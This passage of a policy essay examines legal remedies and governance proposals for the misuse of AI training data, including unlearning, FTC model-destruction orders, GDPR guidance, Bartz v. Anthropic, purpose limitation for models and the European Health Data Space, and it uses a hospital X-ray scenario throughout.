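- Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and then tested them on others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

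These experiments are two years old, and newer methods may do better. But the experiments tested whether a model retained particular facts or passages, while the hospital group would be complaining that its X-rays had made the fracture model better at finding fractures. A method could remove all trace of individual patients and leave that improvement intact. The hospital group should therefore ask the company to compare the corrected model with one trained without the X-rays. This comparison requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid, although a smaller test version might be enough.

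### Orders to destroy models

A regulator can order a company to destroy a model instead of repairing it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, has obtained several such orders. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. According to the FTC, the company had used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, misled some customers about when it applied face recognition, and kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with customers' photos.

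In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled FTC allegations that its diet app for children had collected their data without proper parental consent. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

These orders take away what the company gained from the misuse, which deleting the data alone does not. Compliance is also easier to check than with unlearning, because the company has to stop using the model altogether. But the FTC chooses its own cases and acts mainly for consumers, so the hospital group could complain but could not make it act. Destroying a general-purpose model over one provider's data would also affect everyone who relied on the model, and a regulator or court might well consider that excessive.

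### Whether unlawful training taints later use

European regulators can also order deletion. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board what happens when someone uses a model that a developer trained unlawfully on personal data. The Board set out three cases in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

If the model still contains personal data and the same company later uses it, regulators must decide case by case how far the original breach affects that use. One factor is whether development and use have separate purposes.

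Before using another developer's model that contains personal data, an organisation should make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. A hospital buying the fracture model might ask where the X-rays came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach. The more risk the model poses to people, the more thorough the checks should be.

If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself. The original breach should then not make later use unlawful, even if users enter new personal data, though the GDPR covers how they handle that data. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, or obtain such data by querying it.

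The third case leaves a considerable gap in purpose limitation. A model that detects fractures may well reveal nothing about individual patients. Other hospitals could then use it lawfully under the GDPR, even if the company had trained it for a purpose those patients would never have accepted. The Board also counts resistance to membership inference as evidence that a model is anonymous. So when a model reveals less about its training data, a provider has more difficulty proving a breach, and the model's use is more likely to remain lawful.

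The company would still be responsible for the unlawful training. Regulators can fine it, restrict its processing, or order it to delete the data it used unlawfully. If that is not possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. The opinion guides national regulators but does not bind the courts.

### Damages and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

A provider can also sue for money, and courts do enforce licence terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* cites a 2024 case in which a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching an open-source software licence. In an ordinary contract claim, though, the hospital group would have to show what the breach had cost it. The fracture model would not have damaged the X-rays or stopped the group from licensing them to others, so the group's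 clearest loss would be the fee it could have charged for the extra use. Patients could seek compensation under the GDPR, but they would have to prove actual harm.

The largest payment so far over AI training data concerned pirated books, not a breach of agreed purpose. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI developer over its use of their books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training on the books and scanning printed copies that Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

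The payment therefore depended on how Anthropic had acquired the books. On the judge's reasoning, it could have bought a copy of each book and trained the same models without owing the authors anything more. The case still gives developers a strong reason to check where their data comes from. Jewitt, Li and colleagues describe Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under a permissive licence until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. A developer who trusted that licence could have faced similar claims.

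The hospital group could not rely on *Bartz*, because the group gave the company the X-rays voluntarily and copyright may not protect them. It would do better to state in the contract what the company owes for a breach, for instance a fixed sum for each unauthorised model and a share of any revenue from it. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce sums that they regard as a penalty, so the amount should be related to what a licence for the extra use would have cost.

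## Putting purposes under outside supervision

Even a generous damages clause helps only if the hospital group discovers the breach and wants to act on it. The group rarely sees what the company does with the X-rays, and its interests may differ from its patients'. It could agree to drop the ban on other uses for a high enough fee. The patients did not sign the contract, so they could not use it to stop this. An insurance applicant whom the company's model later assesses has even less say, because their data may never have been included.

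Some scholars and legislators therefore want a body outside the deal to decide what people may do with data and models.

### The harm that data protection law misses

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier make the most detailed proposal of this kind. They imagine researchers at a university hospital who train a model to detect depression and anxiety from voice recordings of psychiatric patients. The patients volunteer because they want to improve diagnosis. The researchers anonymise the data and train the model so that its parameters contain no personal data either.

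An insurer could then buy the model and run it on calls to its telephone hotline. It could also obtain the anonymised recordings and records and train its own model. The GDPR restricts neither transfer, because the data is anonymous. It applies again when the insurer assesses a particular caller, but a caller who refuses consent may not get insurance. The insurer could also build the voice model into a larger one that produces only a price. No diagnosis would appear, so the caller would find it very hard to prove that the voice model had contributed to the price.

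The second route has a precedent. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite a 2023 report in *The Observer* that UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers' health data, had shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

Most of the people harmed in the voice example never volunteered their data, because a model trained on a few thousand patients can make predictions about anyone whose voice an insurer can record. In heise online's interview *AI models*, Ruschemeier argues that consent and opt-outs are the wrong tools for this problem, because people who share their data in effect decide for everyone else too. She seems right about opt-outs at least, since the model would work almost as well on everyone else if one patient withdrew.

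### Moving the rule from the data to the model

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, divide the life of a model into three stages. First, a developer collects data and trains the model. Next, someone stores, copies, sells or combines the trained model. Finally, someone applies it to a person or case. The GDPR generally covers the first and last stages when they involve personal data, but an anonymous model can circulate freely in between. Their proposal, purpose limitation for models, regulates that middle stage. It has two rules:

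1. **For models.** People may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected its training data.
2. **For datasets.** A developer may train a model on a dataset only if it can prove the purposes for which someone originally collected the data, and if the model keeps to them.

Under the first rule, the company could not sell the triage model to an insurer, even if the hospital group agreed. Under the second, an insurer that obtained anonymised copies of the X-rays could not train a pricing model on them.

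However, the rules might not stop the fracture model, because Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give "medical care" as an example of a purpose, and the model fits that description. Their proposal protects people against a harmful change of setting, such as from a clinic to an insurer. A provider that wants to permit one model and forbid a similar one still needs a contract.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier have not settled how closely the purposes of the dataset and the model must match. The wording above is strict, but on their project page they require only that the two purposes be compatible. They reject the factors in the GDPR's compatibility test as far too vague and would prefer lists of permitted and banned purposes.

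### Who would supervise the models

The proposal places most of the work before release:

1. The developer traces the original purpose of its training data, even if someone else collected and anonymised it.
2. It assesses what other people could do with the model, including uses it does not intend.
3. If those uses include high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants, it registers the model with a central authority, which lists it in a public database.
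4. If the developer wants to publish the parameters of a registered model, it waits for the authority's permission. The authority may instead require hosted access, in which the developer keeps the parameters and lets others use the model through an API.

Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, anyone who later reuses the model must keep to its stated purpose. They suggest the European Commission's AI Office as the supervisor but do not specify how it would share the work with national authorities. In the German paper, they add that a body under democratic control should decide which purposes are acceptable, since it can consider people who are not in the data. They presented a similar plan, built around the AI Act's database, at the Oxford Internet Institute in June 2025. The EU has not adopted it.

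Their main complaint about the AI Act is that developers state the intended purpose of their own systems, and may do so in a way that avoids the high-risk category. The Act also does not treat the transfer of a model as a risk. But the second step of their plan has much the same weakness, because a developer that wanted to avoid registration could leave insurance out of its assessment. The authority would need the staff and the power to check models that nobody had registered.

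### Purpose labels on open and anonymised data

In the heise online interview, Mühlhoff extends the argument to open data. He wants licences that limit the purposes for which people can use published data. Combined with the second rule, this would mean that each dataset kept a label stating its original purpose, even after anonymisation.

The hospital group could label the 500 X-rays on its teaching page "medical education". A developer that got the images from someone else would still be bound, because the duty would come from public law and not from a contract or copyright. If the label were lost, as licence terms often are between dataset and application, the second rule would still bar a developer that could not prove the original purpose from training on the data.

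That burden of proof is the strongest part of the proposal, but also the hardest to apply to the web. Most people who write a blog post or upload a photograph do not record a purpose, so a strict reading would rule out most scraped data.

Ruschemeier accepts that datasets are harder to regulate than models. Training a powerful model takes a lot of equipment, which an authority can find, whereas anyone can copy a dataset. She also sees a constitutional problem, because a liberal state must justify each restriction by pointing to a harm, and anonymised data does not generally cause any. She would instead oblige the largest technology companies to train only on data whose origin they can prove. She is "not particularly hopeful", given how much developers have already scraped from the web.

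### Objections to the proposal

#### General-purpose models

A model trained on many datasets could serve only the purposes they all share, and for a general-purpose model there may be no such purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept much of this consequence. They argue in a German paper that general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk should also have a limited purpose, which would rule out models open to any use. A democratic process would draw up a list of permitted purposes, users and settings for these models.

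This is consistent, but it amounts to a ban on the most capable chatbots in their present form. A list of permitted uses that included "answering questions" and "writing text" would exclude as little as the description the CNIL accepts, while a much narrower list would forbid many harmless uses that nobody had thought to include. A list of banned uses seems more workable for these models, although it gives up the main advantage of purpose limitation, which is that purpose limitation also covers harms nobody foresaw.

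#### Openly released weights

During the negotiations over the AI Act, Mozilla (2022) warned against placing full responsibility for compliance on people who publish open-source general-purpose models. It feared that developers would then keep their models secret, which could stifle safety research and later innovation. It wanted developers to share responsibility with the organisations that adapt their models.

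Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule binds the people who use a model and does not forbid publishing it. Where publication is too dangerous, they say, independent researchers could still examine the model through hosted access. But they admit that nobody can easily control or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Hosted access is also a poor substitute for publication in some research, because outsiders who can only send questions to a model cannot study its parameters.

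They argue that the AI Act's exemptions encourage developers to publish models openly to avoid regulation, and cite Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, around the time the exemption was announced. This is weak evidence, because Mistral had already published a model openly that September.

#### The burden on research

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt raised much the same objection as Zarsky, that nobody can fix a purpose for discoveries they have not yet made. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that "basic research" could itself be a valid purpose. Researchers could explore the data freely, and would need a new review only when someone wanted to use the resulting model in practice. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also expect volunteers to be more willing to share data if they trust that it will stay in research.

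This answers Hildebrandt better than stricter forms of purpose limitation do, because the review takes place when people know what the model can do. But it would burden those who turn research into products. A hospital that wanted to use the voice model for its own patients might have to wait for a decision, even though the volunteers had hoped for that use.

#### Enforcement

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the GDPR's purpose limitation "rather toothless" in practice, partly because regulators do not enforce it enough. A new rule could easily prove just as weak. They respond that a public register would give regulators an overview they have never had, and that supervision would no longer depend on individuals who cannot see how others use their data. Mühlhoff considers fines of up to 4% of a company's turnover sensible, if regulators impose them.

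A register would help with large models, whose developers are few and well known. It would help much less with a small model such as the fracture model, which the company could train on ordinary rented computers. If an insurer hid the voice model inside a pricing model, a regulator would probably need the insurer's training records to find it.

### Institutions that judge purposes case by case

Several existing or planned institutions put an intermediary between the data and its user. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) will require a public permit for the secondary use of health data. A trusted research environment is a secure computer system where approved researchers analyse data without taking copies away. In a data trust, trustees manage data on behalf of the people or organisations it comes from. In collective licensing, one society licenses the works of many rights holders.

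| Institution | Who decides | Checks beforehand | Checks afterwards | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHDS | A national health data access body | The purpose, the need for the data and the safeguards | What leaves the secure environment, with fines for misuse | No permits until 2029 |
| Trusted research environment | Usually the data owner or its access committee | The project, the researchers and the data they request | Results, before they leave | Routine for statistics, less settled for trained models |
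| Data trust | Trustees | Whether a request fits the trust's rules | Whatever the contract lets the trustees inspect | Mostly pilots |
| Collective licensing | A society, within the powers its members give it | The type of use and the price | Usage reports and sometimes audits | Long established in music, new for AI |

#### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) made the EHDS law in March 2025. It applies in stages from March 2027 to March 2035, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025). Most of the rules on secondary use start in March 2029, and those for some other kinds of data, including genomic data, start in March 2031.

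Article 53 lists the permitted purposes. Three of them (public health, policy-making and official statistics) are mainly for public bodies. The others are teaching, scientific research related to health, and better care for patients. Research includes developing products and training algorithms for medical devices and AI systems, so a private company can apply. Article 54 bans using the data to make decisions that harm people, to offer them worse terms for jobs, insurance or credit, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco.

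A company must apply to a health data access body, a public authority in each member state. *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026) sets out the order in which the body should assess an application. The guideline comes from TEHDAS2, an EU-backed project preparing for the new system, and is not legally binding. Under the guideline, the body first confirms that the purpose is on the permitted list and then looks for signs of a banned use. It also decides which safeguards the company's project needs, including where the data contains trade secrets or intellectual property.

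The body normally has three months to decide and may take three more. Approved users work with anonymised or pseudonymised data in a secure processing environment and may download only non-personal data. Fines for the most serious breaches, such as putting data to a banned use, can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Patients can opt out, but the system does not require their consent first. SPMS (2025), a Portuguese health agency, explains this poorly in a leaflet, telling citizens that researchers may use their data "with their consent". This seems to support Ruschemeier's point that an opt-out works only if people know about it.

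There are no figures yet on delays or refusals under the EHDS. The nearest comparison is Finland, where the national permit authority, Findata, has handled applications under a similar law since 2020, and researchers have complained about costs and delays.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite the EHDS to show that their own proposal is not radical. But Ruschemeier warns in the heise online interview that the permitted purposes are very broad and that it is unclear who will control anonymised data after a permit holder passes it on.

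#### Trusted research environments and trained models

British research environments commonly follow a framework called the Five Safes, which covers the project, the people, the data, the computer system and the results. OpenSAFELY, which analyses English health records, also lets outsiders compare a program with the project that the platform approved. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, the system runs the programs on the real records, and the public can see a log of what ran.

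Before results leave a secure research environment, trained staff check that the results do not identify anyone. Staff can check a table of averages by eye, but not a model with millions of parameters. GRAIMATTER, a British research project, recommended in 2022 that environments test trained models with simulated attacks, such as membership inference, before releasing them. If a model fails, the researchers can retrain it with more protection, or the environment can keep it inside and let people send it questions.

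These tests cover confidentiality. An insurer could still use a pneumonia model that passed all of them to set prices, unless the project agreement also limited the model's use. NIH's rule against keeping a generative model after the project ends closes this gap for genomic data.

Another weakness, as the Foresight case showed, is that an environment can only enforce the purpose its owner has approved. UK Biobank also vets applications, and defended its work with insurers as health research its volunteers had agreed to. A committee from outside the organisation might have read the consent forms more strictly.

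#### Data trusts and collective licensing

A data trust could bargain for thousands of patients or small publishers who would have no power individually. Its trustees would owe their loyalty to these members and could refuse a request for data, set the purpose for its use and pay an auditor. The EU's Data Governance Act has regulated commercial data intermediaries since 2023. They must remain neutral and may not use the data for their own ends, but the Act does not require them to judge whether a receiver's purpose benefits anyone.

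Trustees also have little power over a developer that can get similar data elsewhere. And their loyalty to members does not protect outsiders. For example, the members of a psychiatric data trust might vote to sell their recordings to an insurer at a high price, and other people would face the consequences.

Communities can also set shared terms without trustees. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, examines the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, written for African language datasets. He argues that ordinary open licences have failed to address differences in power between those who share data and those who profit from it. The licence sets tiered terms for different groups of users. This may make the exchange fairer, but terms based on who the user is do not limit the purpose of that user's model.

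Collective licensing works on a larger scale because collecting societies already have members, tariffs and systems for distributing money. In September 2025 the Swedish music rights society STIM launched a licence for training AI on its members' songs. It requires developers to use outside software that traces which songs influenced an output, so STIM does not rely entirely on the developers' own reports. In some countries, a society can also license works by people who never joined, unless they opt out. Spain's government proposed this for AI training but withdrew the plan in January 2025 after artists objected.

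A standard licence normally permits a broad category of use, such as training a music generator, at a fixed rate. This suits songwriters who mainly want to be paid, but not the hospital group, which cares more about which model the company builds than about the fee.

### The X-rays under a permit

Suppose the hospital group is in the EU and the company applies for the 200,000 X-rays in April 2029:

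1. The company describes the triage model and explains why it needs so many images, and why summary statistics would not be enough.
2. The health data access body finds that training an algorithm for a medical device is a permitted purpose, sees no banned use, and grants a permit by July, or by October if the case is complex.
3. The hospital group supplies the X-rays, without those of patients who have opted out.
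4. The company trains the model inside the secure environment.
5. The company asks to take the model out, and the body has to be satisfied that the parameters contain no personal data.

The permit does not cover the live X-rays. The hospital group would use the model on those to treat patients, so its contract with the company and the GDPR would still govern them.

The hospital group has much less control under the EHDS than it had under its contract. Organisations that hold health data must generally supply it when the body grants a permit, so the group could not refuse just because it disliked the project. If the company later applied to train the fracture model, it would probably succeed, since that is also health research. The company would have to ask first and would appear in a public record, but the body would make the final decision.

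An application to use health data to price insurance would fail at once, but one for a chatbot would be harder to judge. A model that answers doctors' questions could count as health research, while a general-purpose chatbot that also wrote advertisements would be difficult to fit into any permitted purpose. Heise online's interviewer noted that Karl Lauterbach, then Germany's health minister, had said in late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were already queuing for pseudonymised health data.

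Supervision becomes much weaker after the fifth step. The bans on certain uses cover health data that a company obtains through the system, but it is unclear whether they also cover an anonymous model trained on that data. If they do not, the company could sell the triage model to an insurer that could never have obtained a permit itself. Purpose limitation for models would close this gap by binding the insurer to the purpose for which the hospital group collected the X-rays.
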